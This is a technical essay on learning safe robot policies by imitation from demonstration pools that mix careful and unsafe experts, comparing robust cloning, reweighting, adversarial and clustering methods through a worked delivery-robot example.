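| The learner knows the reward | An expert who gives up reward may be obeying a constraint | Ask the experts, or watch them where the fast way is plainly safe | Drivers on hourly pay take the long way for the money |
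| Some trips have safety labels | Direct evidence about those trips | Ask a second reviewer to label the same trips | The reviewer passes every trip that ends without a collision |

**Most demonstrations are safe.** This assumption is enough to choose between the two towns, because it rules out the one where seven of the ten drivers are unsafe. Median-of-means cloning, which compares policies by their median loss over blocks of the pool, depends on it. The assumption cannot be confirmed from the pool alone, but checking 30 of the 100 trips at random would usually put the unsafe share between about 16% and 44%, enough to show that most trips are safe. A set of known safe trips is less useful, because unlabelled trips that look different may also be safe. Seo and colleagues call the safe share "notoriously hard to identify" in this situation, and their method avoids estimating it.

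**Each expert is consistent.** There are about 10³⁰ ways to mark 100 trips as safe or unsafe, but only 1,024 if the log includes driver numbers and each driver is consistent. The labelings for both towns are still among them, so consistency does not determine which is correct, but it makes other evidence more informative. More than half of the unsafe trips end without a collision, so one clean trip is weak evidence that a driver is safe. The chance that a shortcut driver completes all ten trips without a collision is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). If the log lacks driver numbers, clustering may recover the groups.

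Assuming that safe experts overlap is also not enough to identify them, because unsafe experts can agree with each other too. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, study a method that combines several models and abstains when they disagree. To guarantee that the system is safe and still gives answers, they need a safe majority as well as overlap. The method discards some good outputs, which they accept because a model that outperforms all the others could also be the malicious one.

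**The learner knows the reward.** If every driver wants speed, the seven who take the long way are giving up speed, probably to avoid something, which suggests that this is the town where the shortcuts are dangerous. But this inference requires treating the three fast drivers as ignoring the danger, and methods that infer constraints usually assume that all the demonstrations obey them. Gaurav and colleagues expect their method, when given flawed demonstrations, to learn constraints that make those demonstrations look optimal. Because the method limits an average over trips, it could accept 1.5 shortcuts per trip if it were given the whole pool.

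One reliable safety label is enough to tell the two towns apart if the learner also knows that a route is equally risky whoever drives it. A label based only on the outcome is much weaker evidence, since most unsafe trips would be labeled safe.

### Why skill is a poor stand-in for safety

Speed, reward and consistency are often easier to measure than safety, but selecting demonstrations by them can favour the unsafe ones. If each stretch takes three minutes by the long way and two by the shortcut, a careful trip takes 15 minutes and an unsafe one takes ten. A developer who keeps the fastest 30 trips therefore gets the 30 unsafe ones. A clone trained on those trips averages 0.5 collisions per trip, compared with 0.15 for a clone of the whole pool. Keeping the fastest 50 gives 0.3, and no cut-off gives an average below 0.15.

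High reward often goes with high cost in the simulated benchmarks too. Seo and colleagues cloned ten high-reward trajectories in each of 38 tasks, and the resulting policy stayed within the cost limit in only five of the tasks.

Slow driving is not always safe, although choosing the slowest trips would work for the robot. On their real robot, Seo and colleagues trained one policy only on cautious demonstrations. That policy took 36 seconds to reach the goal and spent 3.8% of its time too close to obstacles. Their own method took 17 seconds and never came too close. The slower policy was clearly not the safer one in these trials, though each policy had only ten.

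Methods for cleaning robot data also measure things other than safety. *CuraEval* (2026) compares scores based on the shape of the motion, information, and how much a demonstration helps the trained policy. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) defines quality as a direct contribution to performance, so if performance is measured by delivery time, the shortcut trips would rank highest.

*Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) favors demonstrations in which the state strongly predicts the action, and assumes that all demonstrations complete the task. In the robot's pool, removing either group of drivers makes every remaining action fully predictable from the junction. Predictability therefore gives no reason to drop the three fast drivers rather than the seven careful ones, except that there are fewer fast drivers.

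Estimating each driver's expertise leads back to the majority as well. In the model of Beliaev and colleagues, a driver with expertise $\rho$ follows the ideal policy $\pi^*$ with weight $\rho$ and otherwise acts at random:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho}{|A|},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Training chooses $\pi^*$ and the expertise levels together, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Suppose $\pi^*$ always takes the long way. The model then fits the careful drivers perfectly with an expertise of 1. The best it can do for the fast drivers is an expertise of 0, which gives each of their choices a probability of one half. The average loss is 0.3 × 0.69, or 0.21. If $\pi^*$ always takes the shortcut, the loss is 0.7 × 0.69, or 0.49, so the model settles on the long way.

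That is the right answer where the shortcuts are dangerous, but the model reaches it because most of the drivers are careful. It rates the three shortcut drivers as random, even though they are perfectly consistent. If six of the ten drivers took the shortcut, the model would learn the shortcut and give the careful drivers an expertise of 0.

### When the safe experts are a minority

Now suppose only three of the ten drivers are careful. Methods that rely on the majority would wrongly copy the other seven, but the learner can still narrow down the possibilities.

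Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, begin with a version of the two-worlds problem. Half the data are real and half are fake, and the two halves are identical except that the fake half has a different mean. Because the learner cannot tell which half is real, they allow it to return several answers, which is called list-decodable learning. A problem is list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can output at most $m$ candidates, at least one of which is within a chosen error of the truth.

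If a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is good, about $1/\alpha$ candidates are enough for some problems, including estimating a mean. With three careful drivers in ten, that is about three. The algorithm makes no assumptions about the bad data. Bad points that resemble the good ones do little harm, and those that would pull the answer far away have to look different, so the algorithm can separate them. For estimating a mean, the best candidate has an error of at most

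$$O\!\left(\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of the good points in any direction. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.51, a single candidate is enough.

To apply this to the robot, we can describe each trip by five numbers, with a 1 for each shortcut and a 0 for each long way. The careful trips are all zeros and the unsafe ones all ones. The list would have a candidate near each group, which leaves only two or three policies to consider, but it would not show which one the robot should use. Picking one of two at random brings back the bound of one half, and averaging them produces a mixed policy like the clone's.

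But a short list greatly reduces the checking needed. Charikar and colleagues expect about $\log m$ verified data points to be enough to choose among $m$ candidates. For the robot, one trip known to be safe would be sufficient. A person could also watch each candidate drive in a simulator, which is much less work than reviewing 100 trips.

These guarantees don't carry over easily to cloning. The short-list theorem requires a strongly convex loss, meaning it curves upwards at no less than a fixed rate in every direction, and the losses used to train neural networks generally are not strongly convex. Charikar and colleagues also describe their more general bound as "essentially vacuous" for linear classification, which is close to cloning a choice between two actions. At $\alpha=0.3$ the bound is about 1.8, ignoring constants, while guessing each action with probability one half gives a loss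 of only 0.69.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that one candidate is close to the average of the good data. That candidate may still be unsafe, because the average of two safe routes can lead into a wall. Treating each route as a separate group avoids this problem but makes the list longer. If the three careful drivers took three different routes, each would supply only 10% of the pool, and the list would need about ten candidates.

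## Training methods that assume most demonstrations are safe

When most of the experts are careful, the delivery robot can stay safe by taking the most common action at each junction. It can find that action by counting, because the log has 100 records of each junction and there are only two possible actions. Counting doesn't work for most real logs. For example, a walking robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, and its actions are forces on several joints, which can take any value in a range.

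Between 2020 and 2023, researchers published several methods that look for good behaviour in a mixed pool without counting how many demonstrations are good. Most of these methods follow the majority. The researchers designed them for noisy or clumsy demonstrations and scored the results by reward, which doesn't establish whether the methods also remove unsafe behaviour.

### Cloning from the median batch

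Ordinary cloning minimises an average loss, which a few extreme records can shift a long way, whereas a median is much harder to shift. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to build a more robust version of cloning. Its corruption model starts with $N$ state-action pairs from one good expert. An adversary then picks any fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs, below one half, and changes them to anything. The robot's pool fits this model with $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

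Training repeats four steps:

1. Shuffle the pairs and split them into batches of $b$ pairs each.
2. Compute the policy's average loss on each batch.
3. Find the batch with the median loss.
4. Adjust the policy to reduce the loss on that batch alone.

A batch full of strange actions usually has a very high loss, so it is rarely the median and rarely affects the policy.

The version with a guarantee trains two policies against each other. With $\ell_j(\pi)$ for the loss of policy $\pi$ on batch $j$, it solves

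$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\pi'}\ \operatorname*{median}_{j}\ \big(\ell_j(\pi)-\ell_j(\pi')\big).$$

Training adjusts the rival $\pi'$ to beat $\pi$ on more than half of the batches, and adjusts $\pi$ to prevent this. If $\pi$ is the good expert's policy, no rival can do much better than $\pi$ on most batches.

The batch size must satisfy $b \le 1/(3\varepsilon)$. A corrupted pair can spoil only its own batch, so $\varepsilon N$ corrupted pairs spoil at most $\varepsilon N$ batches. The rule creates at least three times that many batches, so at least two-thirds are clean. A batch can hold 33 pairs at 1% corruption, three at 10%, and only one at the robot's 30%. Above one third, the rule allows less than one pair per batch, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though the corruption model allows rates up to one half.

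The theorem assumes that the learner chooses from a finite set of policies $\Pi$ that includes the good expert's policy $\pi_E$. With probability at least $1-c\,\delta$, where $c$ is a constant, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_E}\big\|\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\big\|_{TV}^2=O\!\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}+\tau\right).$$

The total variation distance on the left is 0 when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and 1 when they never choose the same action. The part with $N$ is sampling error, of the same order as for cloning clean data. The residual $\tau$ is the final value of the min-max objective. According to Liu and colleagues, it has a part of order $1/b$, which more data does not reduce, and a part due to imperfect optimisation. With one pair per batch, $1/b$ is 1, the largest possible value of the left side, so the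 bound guarantees almost nothing about the robot's behaviour.

The guarantee is even weaker for long tasks, because the matching bound on lost reward multiplies the square root of the right-hand side by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, 1% corruption and batches of 33, this bound is about 17 times the largest possible loss, ignoring constants.

The robot example shows that the residual is a real weakness and not just slack in the proof. Suppose each candidate policy favors one route at each junction, taking it with probability 0.99. The policy that favors the long way everywhere has a loss of 0.01 on 350 of the 500 decisions. A policy that favors the shortcut at two junctions and the long way at the other three has a loss of 0.01 on 270 decisions (2 × 30 + 3 × 70). That is still more than half, so its median loss is also 0.01, and no other candidate has a lower loss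 on most decisions. The two policies therefore score equally under the objective, although the second averages about 0.2 collisions per trip, more than the plain clone's 0.15.

Liu and colleagues write that a small final value guarantees that the policy is accurate. But in this example, the value is zero for a policy that is wrong at two in every five junctions, no matter how many trips the log contains, so the $1/b$ part has to be added separately.

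Making each trip a batch would solve the problem here. Seventy of the 100 batches would then come from careful drivers, so the median batch would be a careful trip, and its loss would reveal even one shortcut. Shuffling individual decisions discards the information that unsafe decisions tend to occur in the same trips.

In practice the method did better than expected from its theorem. Liu and colleagues tested it on four simulated running robots, usually with 60,000 recorded pairs. They replaced the actions in up to 20% of the pairs, chosen at random, with either random values or values at one end of the allowed range. Robust cloning earned close to the expert's reward throughout, while ordinary cloning's reward collapsed. At 20% corruption, the batch rule already allows only one pair per batch. The method took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as cloning clean data to reach 95% of the expert's score.

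### Weighting actions by the previous clone

A year earlier, Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, had used the clone itself to judge the data. They assume an expert who acts optimally except that, with a small probability at each step, some other policy chooses the action. Their method trains an ordinary clone, then trains a new one in which each recorded action counts in proportion to the probability that the old clone gave it:

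$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

They ran five rounds of this, and in each round they averaged five networks trained on separate parts of the data.

The robot's first clone takes the long way with probability 0.7. In the next round, the long way has a total weight of 0.7 × 0.7 and the shortcut 0.3 × 0.3, so the probability of the long way rises to 0.84. Each round multiplies the odds of taking the long way by 7/3. After five rounds, the robot takes the long way 98.6% of the time and averages 0.007 collisions per trip instead of 0.15. The method requires no labels and no practice in the environment.

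Sasaki and Yamashina scaled reward so that random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1. With 50,000 noisy pairs, a single clone averaged 0.20 over four simulated robots, compared with 0.44 for an ensemble of five clones and 0.75 for their method. Their method's scores ranged from 0.36 on one walking robot to 1.06 on HalfCheetah.

Another experiment pooled demonstrations with noise in 5% to 100% of their steps, so that just over half of all the recorded actions were random. The method still scored between 1.00 and 1.09 on three robots. It did not need a majority of good actions there, because the expert's actions cluster while random actions scatter over the whole range, so the expert's behaviour can be the most common even when it makes up well under half of the records.

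The reverse case matters more for safety. The method did worse when the wrong action was always the same one than when errors were random. Sasaki and Yamashina list as one of its limitations that the policy moves towards the wrong actions if they form the main cluster.

### Training against a classifier

Adversarial imitation learning uses a classifier to match the distribution of the policy's behaviour to that of the demonstrations. The best-known method, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), trains the classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour, and rewards the policy for behaviour that the classifier scores as demonstrated. If the demonstrations mix safe and unsafe behaviour, the policy reproduces that mixture.

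RIL-Co, the 2020 method of Tangkaratt and colleagues, changes both the data and the loss. Its model of the pool is

$$\rho' = \alpha\,\rho_E+(1-\alpha)\,\rho_N,\qquad \alpha>\tfrac12,$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_N$ are the visitation distributions of good and bad behaviour. The classifier $g$ treats the whole pool as positive examples. Its negative examples are a mixture, with a fraction $\lambda$ from bad demonstrations and the rest from the policy's own behaviour. Many of these labels are wrong, since the pool contains bad behaviour and the policy's behaviour gets better during training.

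A symmetric loss makes such errors harmless on average. It satisfies $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)=c$ for some constant $c$, as the sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{z})$ does with $c=1$. The loss on an example with the wrong label is then $c$ minus the loss it would have with the right one, so wrong labels cancel some of the right ones and do no other damage. Let $\kappa$ be the fraction of the policy's behaviour that is good, and assume that the rest resembles the bad demonstrations. The classifier's average loss on the available data, $R_{\text{noisy}}$, is related to its average loss on correctly labelled data, $R_{\text{true}}$, by

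$$R_{\text{noisy}}(g)=\big(\alpha-\kappa(1-\lambda)\big)\,R_{\text{true}}(g)+\frac{c}{2}\big(1-\alpha+\kappa(1-\lambda)\big).$$

Only $R_{\text{true}}(g)$ depends on the classifier. If the factor in front of it is positive, the classifier that is best on the noisy data is also best on the true labels. Tangkaratt and colleagues set $\lambda=0.5$, which makes the factor at least $\alpha-0.5$. This bound is positive exactly when good behaviour makes up more than half of the data.

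The policy, by contrast, is trained towards behaviour that raises the classifier's loss. If the loss counts errors, the best classifier's loss for the robot is $0.15+0.25\kappa$. This rises from 0.275 when the robot tosses a coin at each junction to 0.40 when it always takes the long way, so training favours the long way. With $\lambda=0$, the factor would reach zero at $\kappa=0.7$, and training would stop there, with the robot matching the pool's mixture.

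Nobody has marked any demonstrations as bad, so RIL-Co uses the ones that the classifier scores lowest as its bad examples. A classifier that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes, so RIL-Co uses co-pseudo-labelling, which splits the demonstrations between two classifiers and has each select bad examples for the other. If six of the ten drivers took the shortcut, this procedure would mark the long way as bad.

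Tangkaratt and colleagues tested noise rates from 0 to 0.4 on simulated robots and found RIL-Co more robust than the methods they compared it with, though they reported the final scores only in graphs. The policy collected 20 million samples in the simulator. At five decisions per trip, that would be four million deliveries for the robot, and a policy that chooses at random at each junction has a collision on about every fourth trip. Without a good simulator, training would therefore do far more harm than the three unsafe drivers.

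Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, do not require most demonstrations to be good. They treat the pool as unlabelled and assume that some fraction matches what the policy currently does. The classifier in effect subtracts this fraction and treats the rest as the behaviour to copy. An untrained policy acts badly, so the subtraction should remove bad demonstrations first.

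They found that subtracting 0.7 of the policy's behaviour usually worked best. If the robot picks each route half the time, the method subtracts 0.35 from each. This leaves 0.35 of the long way and none of the shortcut, so the robot learns to take the long way. But once it always does, the method subtracts all 0.7 of the long way and leaves only shortcuts to copy. Training converges to a policy that takes the shortcut on 30% of trips, with 0.15 collisions per trip. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, the optimal policy imitates the entire pool. Any benefit comes from learning the good part of the pool before the bad part, so it depends on when training stops.

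Even so, their reward scores were better than GAIL's. Each pool drew equally from one good policy and three worse ones, so only 25% of the demonstrations were good.

| Task and source of the worse demonstrations | GAIL | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, half-trained policies | 1,179 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained policies | 2,159 | 3,276 |
| Walker2d, half-trained policies | 1,873 | 2,482 |
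| Ant, noisy actions | 1,797 | 2,426 |
| HalfCheetah, noisy actions | 2,758 | 3,983 |
| Walker2d, noisy actions | 2,786 | 3,343 |

The gains ranged from 20% to 52%, but two of the six were not statistically significant at the 5% level. The method also ranked first of five methods on a robot assembly task with ten human demonstrations, three of which were good. On Ant, Sasaki and Yamashina's reweighting method clearly beat plain cloning when half of the demonstrations were good, but did worse than cloning when fewer than a quarter were.

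The assumption about the untrained policy is a poor fit for safety. Subtracting the untrained policy's behaviour helps in these tests because that behaviour resembles clumsy demonstrations. It doesn't resemble the behaviour of skilled drivers who take dangerous shortcuts.

### Where unsafe behaviour differs from noise

The robot's three unsafe drivers always agree with each other, whereas random errors rarely coincide. This gives the unsafe drivers much more influence than their share of the pool suggests, especially in states where the careful drivers are few or divided. The effect is clear in the reweighting method, where after five rounds the probability of each action is proportional to the fifth power of its share of the records in that state.

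| Situation | Unsafe share of the records there | Plain clone acts unsafely | After five rounds of reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, seven careful drivers agree | 30% | 30% | 1.4% |
| Junction, careful drivers split over four safe routes (2, 2, 2, 1) | 30% | 30% | 71% |
| Alley that shortcut drivers use on every trip and careful drivers on one trip in five | 68% | 68% | 98% |
| Junction, six of ten drivers take the shortcut | 60% | 60% | 88% |

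In the first three rows, seven of the ten drivers are careful, so a developer who checked a random sample of trips would correctly conclude that most are safe. The method still makes the robot more dangerous in two of these rows. If all five junctions on a trip have four safe routes, collisions rise from 0.15 to 0.36 per trip.

Places like the alley, where most records are unsafe, are likely to be common in practice, because unsafe experts go to places that careful experts avoid. For example, speeding drivers enter bends faster than careful drivers ever do, so nearly all records of fast cornering come from speeding drivers. Random noise at single steps produces fewer such places, because the expert behaves safely again at the next step.

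The early experiments tested this only in part. Liu and colleagues spread their altered actions evenly over the log. Sasaki and Yamashina also drew errors independently at each step, although the wrong action was always the same. The half-trained policies of Wang and colleagues most resemble unsafe experts, since each one behaves consistently for whole trajectories. But they get less reward than the good policy, whereas in the simulated safety tasks described earlier the unsafe trajectories got more reward than the safe ones. All three groups scored their policies by reward and did not measure safety cost.

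### Rare actions that keep people safe

A method that discards unusual records can discard the ones that matter most. Suppose emergency braking makes up 1% of a car's recorded steps. If the policy never brakes, the batches that contain braking have a high loss, and the median excludes them unless they make up more than half of all batches, which requires batches of at least 69 pairs. The rule $b\le 1/(3\varepsilon)$ allows batches this large only if less than 0.5% of the pool is corrupt. Liu and colleagues criticise reweighting because it can play down good examples that are hard to fit, but their median has the same weakness.

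*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) addresses this problem for robot arms. Most of an arm's recorded steps move it from place to place, and the grasp is rare, yet the task fails without it. The method therefore compares each record with its nearest neighbours instead of the whole pool. It compresses the states and actions with a neural network, measures how densely other records surround each one, and flags records that are much more isolated than their neighbours. Even a small group of similar grasps can therefore avoid being flagged.

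The method then labels the less isolated half of the states as clean and the other half as noisy, however much noise there really is, and does the same for the actions. It trains diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, on the clean halves and uses them to repair the noisy ones, replacing each suspect action with one that suits the state, or each suspect state with one that suits the action. According to Chen and colleagues, this beat existing methods, including Sasaki and Yamashina's, on arm, hand and walking tasks.

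The replacement could improve or reduce safety. A lone swerve to avoid a child looks like an error, so the model might replace it with ordinary driving. Thirty identical shortcuts at each junction form a dense group, so the model would probably treat them as clean.

### Noisy experts in long tasks

Other recent methods make the assumption about human error more specific. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) lets the robot consider actions close to those the person showed, which suits a person who overshoots a target or has an unsteady hand. It is less suited to a person who takes a shortcut, because a shortcut is a different route rather than a small deviation from the longer one. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) has proven error bounds that do not depend on how much of the pool is corrupt, but it needs a small set of verified clean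 trajectories, which an unlabelled pool lacks.

The most detailed theory comes from Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. Their noisy expert is

$$\pi_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\pi^*+\eta\,\nu,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the clean expert's policy, $\nu$ produces the errors, and $\eta$ is the probability of drawing from $\nu$ at each step. The learner sees only the noisy expert but has to match the clean one. With a fixed set of trajectories of $H$ steps, the number needed can grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$, even if the learner knows both $\eta$ and $\nu$. A lower bound shows that no method working from recorded trajectories alone avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

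An error can take the expert to states that an expert without noise never reaches, and the rest of the trajectory may then be of no use. If 30% of steps are noisy, 17% of five-step trajectories contain no noise, compared with about two in 100 million 50-step trajectories.

The robot's pool doesn't have this problem, because 70 of its 100 trips are careful from start to finish, and would be even if every trip had 50 junctions. When each expert behaves consistently, the pool contains plenty of clean trajectories, and the difficulty is identifying them. Sriraman and colleagues leave errors that affect whole trajectories to future work.

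They do give an exact condition for recovering the clean expert when $\eta$ and $\nu$ are unknown. It applies if the clean expert always takes the same action in the same state, and if $\nu$ never puts more than probability $\rho$ on any one action. The clean expert's action then has a probability of at least $1-\eta$, and any other action has at most $\eta\rho$. The clean action is certain to be the most common one if

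$$1-\eta>\eta\rho,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \eta(1+\rho)<1.$$

If the errors spread evenly over 100 actions, $\rho$ is 0.01 and the learner can tolerate noise on up to 99% of steps. This explains why Sasaki and Yamashina could succeed with more than half of the actions random. If the errors are always the same action, as when unsafe experts agree with each other, $\rho$ is 1 and the noise has to stay below one half. The condition then requires a majority for the safe action in every state. The alley does not meet this condition, and neither does the junction with four safe routes, because the careful drivers there do not all take the same action.

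To avoid the exponential growth, Sriraman and colleagues let the policy act and ask the noisy expert what it would do in each state the policy reaches. A wrong answer then doesn't affect which states come next. Their algorithm for unknown noise needs no more rounds of questions for a long task than for a short one. In the robot example, the robot would ask one of the ten drivers, picked at random, for advice at every junction. Three answers in ten would be unsafe, but asking repeatedly would reveal the majority's choice. The approach requires experts who are still available to answer questions, so it can't be used with only a fixed pool of demonstrations.

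They tested this with language models as experts and learners. In one task, a small model had to add 31 numbers and keep only the remainder after division by 7, showing each intermediate step. The noisy expert had a 20% chance of an error at each token, and everything it wrote after the first error was random. Learners trained on its recorded answers were still failing after more than a million examples, while those trained with the new method reached perfect accuracy. On school-level maths problems, the noisy expert never answered correctly, and only learners trained with one version of the new method learned anything from it.

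These experiments measured accuracy, and the theorems are stated for reward, so neither covers safety cost directly. The proofs carry over to cost because they bound the distance between the learner's trajectory distribution and the clean expert's. If the two distributions are close and the cost of an episode is bounded, the expected costs are also close. The learner is then about as safe as the clean expert, but the theory distinguishes that expert only by its actions being the most common.

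## Sorting the trajectories by the expert who produced them

The robot's unsafe decisions tend to occur in the same trips, but a learner misses this pattern if it counts choices separately at each junction. If it compares whole trips, it can use the pattern to separate the two kinds of driver and train one policy per group. This can work even when most drivers take shortcuts, because the safe group doesn't have to be the larger one.

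### Guessing types and fitting policies in turn

Suppose each trajectory has a hidden type $z$, such as "careful" or "unsafe", and each type has its own policy $\pi_z$ and supplies a share $w_z$ of the pool. The learner could clone each group separately if the types were known, or infer which policy probably produced each trajectory if the policies were known. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between these two problems.

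The first step computes the probability that trajectory $i$ is of type $z$, given the current policies:

$$r_i(z)=\frac{w_z\prod_t \pi_z(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_{z'} w_{z'}\prod_t \pi_{z'}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The second step clones the pool once per type, counting each trajectory in proportion to that probability:

$$\pi_z\leftarrow\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_i r_i(z)\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad w_z\leftarrow\frac1N\sum_i r_i(z).$$

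The environment's own randomness cancels out of the first formula, because it is the same for every type.

The problem is harder if the robot's drivers are slightly inconsistent. Suppose careful drivers take the shortcut at 10% of junctions and unsafe drivers take it at 90%. Unsafe drivers still supply 30% of the trips, so the odds that a trip is unsafe start at 3 to 7. Each shortcut multiplies those odds by nine (0.9/0.1), and each long way divides them by nine.

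| Shortcuts in the trip | Odds of the unsafe type | Probability of the unsafe type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 138,000 | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 1 to 1,700 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 1 to 21 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 3.9 to 1 | 79% |
| 4 | 312 to 1 | 99.7% |
| 5 | 25,000 to 1 | 99.996% |

If the learner assigns each trip to its more probable type, it misclassifies fewer than one trip in 100 on average. If it judged each decision separately, it would get 10% of them wrong.

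The table takes the shortcut probabilities (10% and 90%) and the unsafe share (30%) as given, but EM can estimate them. Suppose it starts with shortcut probabilities of 40% and 60% and equal shares, and the log matches the true probabilities exactly. After one round, the estimated shortcut probabilities are 15% and 66%. After four, they are 10% and 89%, with an unsafe share of about 30%. But if both types start with the same shortcut probability, every trip is equally likely under both, and EM never separates the two policies.

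Trips also need at least three junctions to determine the three unknowns, which are the two shortcut probabilities and the share. A log of one-junction trips gives only the overall frequency of shortcuts, and many combinations of the unknowns would produce the same frequency.

### How well the groups match the real sources

Hu, Wang and Du (2025) tested a simpler version of this procedure in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. This version assigns each trajectory entirely to the policy that makes it most probable. They prove that it stops after finitely many rounds, and in their tests it always took fewer than 20.

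Normalised mutual information measures how well the groups match the true sources, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they match exactly. On four simulated robots, each with a pool drawn from a half-trained and a fully trained policy, the scores ran from 0.92 to 0.99. Single runs were much less reliable (only a quarter found the right groups on Hopper), so the method ran several times and kept the run with the highest likelihood. Grouping trajectories by total reward worked on HalfCheetah (0.97) but not on Ant (0.05).

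The method scored only 0.12 on a task in which three policies steered a ball to the same target and differed only near the start. One network could imitate all three with little extra loss, so separating them had little benefit. Unsafe experts may pose the same problem, since an unsafe driver may differ from a safe one only in running a single red light during a day of driving.

Different groupings can also fit the data equally well. In an example adapted from Hu and colleagues, each record covers one of two junctions, A or B, and the log contains both the long way and the shortcut at each. The drivers could be one who always takes the long way and one who always takes the shortcut, or one who takes the shortcut only at A and one who takes it only at B.

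An earlier route to unsupervised types builds on GAIL, the classifier-based method. In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) give the policy an extra input, a code $c$ drawn at random for each episode. A second network $Q$ tries to recover the code from the policy's behaviour, and training rewards the policy for making this possible. It does so by raising a lower bound on the mutual information between code and trajectory,

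$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c\mid\tau)\big]+H(c)\le I(c;\tau),$$

where $H(c)$ is the entropy of the code. Each code value then comes to produce its own style of behaviour. With 80 recorded drives in a racing simulator, the codes separated passing on the left from passing on the right for 81.9% of recorded steps, compared with 55.4% for ordinary clustering. To save computation, $Q$ looks at single steps instead of whole trajectories. The method also needs a simulator to practise in.

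### A constraint and a policy for each type

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, apply sorting to safety constraints. Their method, MMICRL, assumes that the learner knows the reward and can practise in the environment. It repeats these steps:

1. Let the current policy for each type generate trajectories, and fit a density model $p(s,a\mid z)$ to them.
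2. Assign each recorded trajectory to the type with the largest $\sum_t\log p(s_t,a_t\mid z)$.
3. For each group, infer a constraint that explains which rewarding actions its members avoid.
4. Train a policy for each type to earn reward within that type's constraint, with a bonus for behaving differently from the other types.

The density covers states as well as actions, so both where a driver goes and what the driver does there count as evidence of the driver's type. A trip through an alley used mostly by shortcut drivers is evidence of the unsafe type, however slowly the driver goes. The method also assumes in advance that all types are equally common. For a trip with three shortcuts and two long ways, this assumption would raise the probability of the unsafe type from 79% to 90%.

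Qiao and colleagues argue that the types are identifiable because no two policies have the same visitation distribution. That premise is true, but the pool contains only a mixture of these distributions, and the example with junctions A and B shows that different sets of policies can produce the same mixture.

MMICRL was tested on four simulated robots. Each pool mixed demonstrations from two types of robot that moved in opposite directions and had to stay out of different zones. The comparison method fitted a single constraint to the whole pool.

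| Robot | Violation rate, single constraint (type 1 / type 2) | Violation rate, MMICRL (type 1 / type 2) |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Ant | 0% / 67% | 0% / 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 55% / 28% |
| Walker | 100% / 100% | 31% / 25% |

Averaged over the eight cases, violations fell from 75% to 17%. A variant that identified types from single steps, as InfoGAIL does, averaged 58%. MMICRL also recovered when the researchers deliberately gave 20% of the trajectories the wrong type in the first round of training. Still, 55% is far too high for a safety constraint. The individual figures are also uncertain because each method had only three training runs.

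Every expert in these pools obeyed the constraint for its own type, and the violation rate counts only breaches of that constraint. Given the original pool, with a reward for speed, MMICRL would probably infer a ban on shortcuts for the seven careful drivers and no ban for the other three. The policy learned from those three would take every shortcut and average 0.5 collisions per trip, but its violation rate would be zero. A preliminary test on German motorway data had the same structure. One type of car kept at least 20 metres from other vehicles and the other at least 40, and the method learned both habits but could not determine whether 20 metres was enough.

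This gap reflects how researchers usually pose the problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes pools in which all experts obey one constraint and pools in which each type of expert obeys its own. Neither case includes an expert who breaks a rule that everyone should follow.

### Estimating skill when the log names the experts

If the log has driver numbers, the learner can group the trips by driver without any clustering, and only has to judge the drivers. ILEED, the method of Beliaev and colleagues, judges them by skill. The version described earlier has one expertise score per driver, but in the full version the score of driver $i$ depends on the state:

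$$\rho_i(s)=\sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big).$$

The vector $f(s)$ describes which skills the state requires, $\omega_i$ describes how good the driver is at each, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The method learns $f$ and $\omega$ along with the shared ideal policy.

ILEED can learn from a small minority of good experts if the others act randomly. In a grid world where hitting an obstacle ends the episode with a large penalty, one of ten experts was skilled and nine acted almost at random. Behavior cloning on the pooled data scored 0.18, while ILEED scored 0.91. The gains were smaller on human data. On a task where a robot arm places a nut on a rod, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time, averaged over seven mixtures of operators, compared with 61.6% for behavior cloning with memory. When the data included every operator, the two methods tied at 78%.

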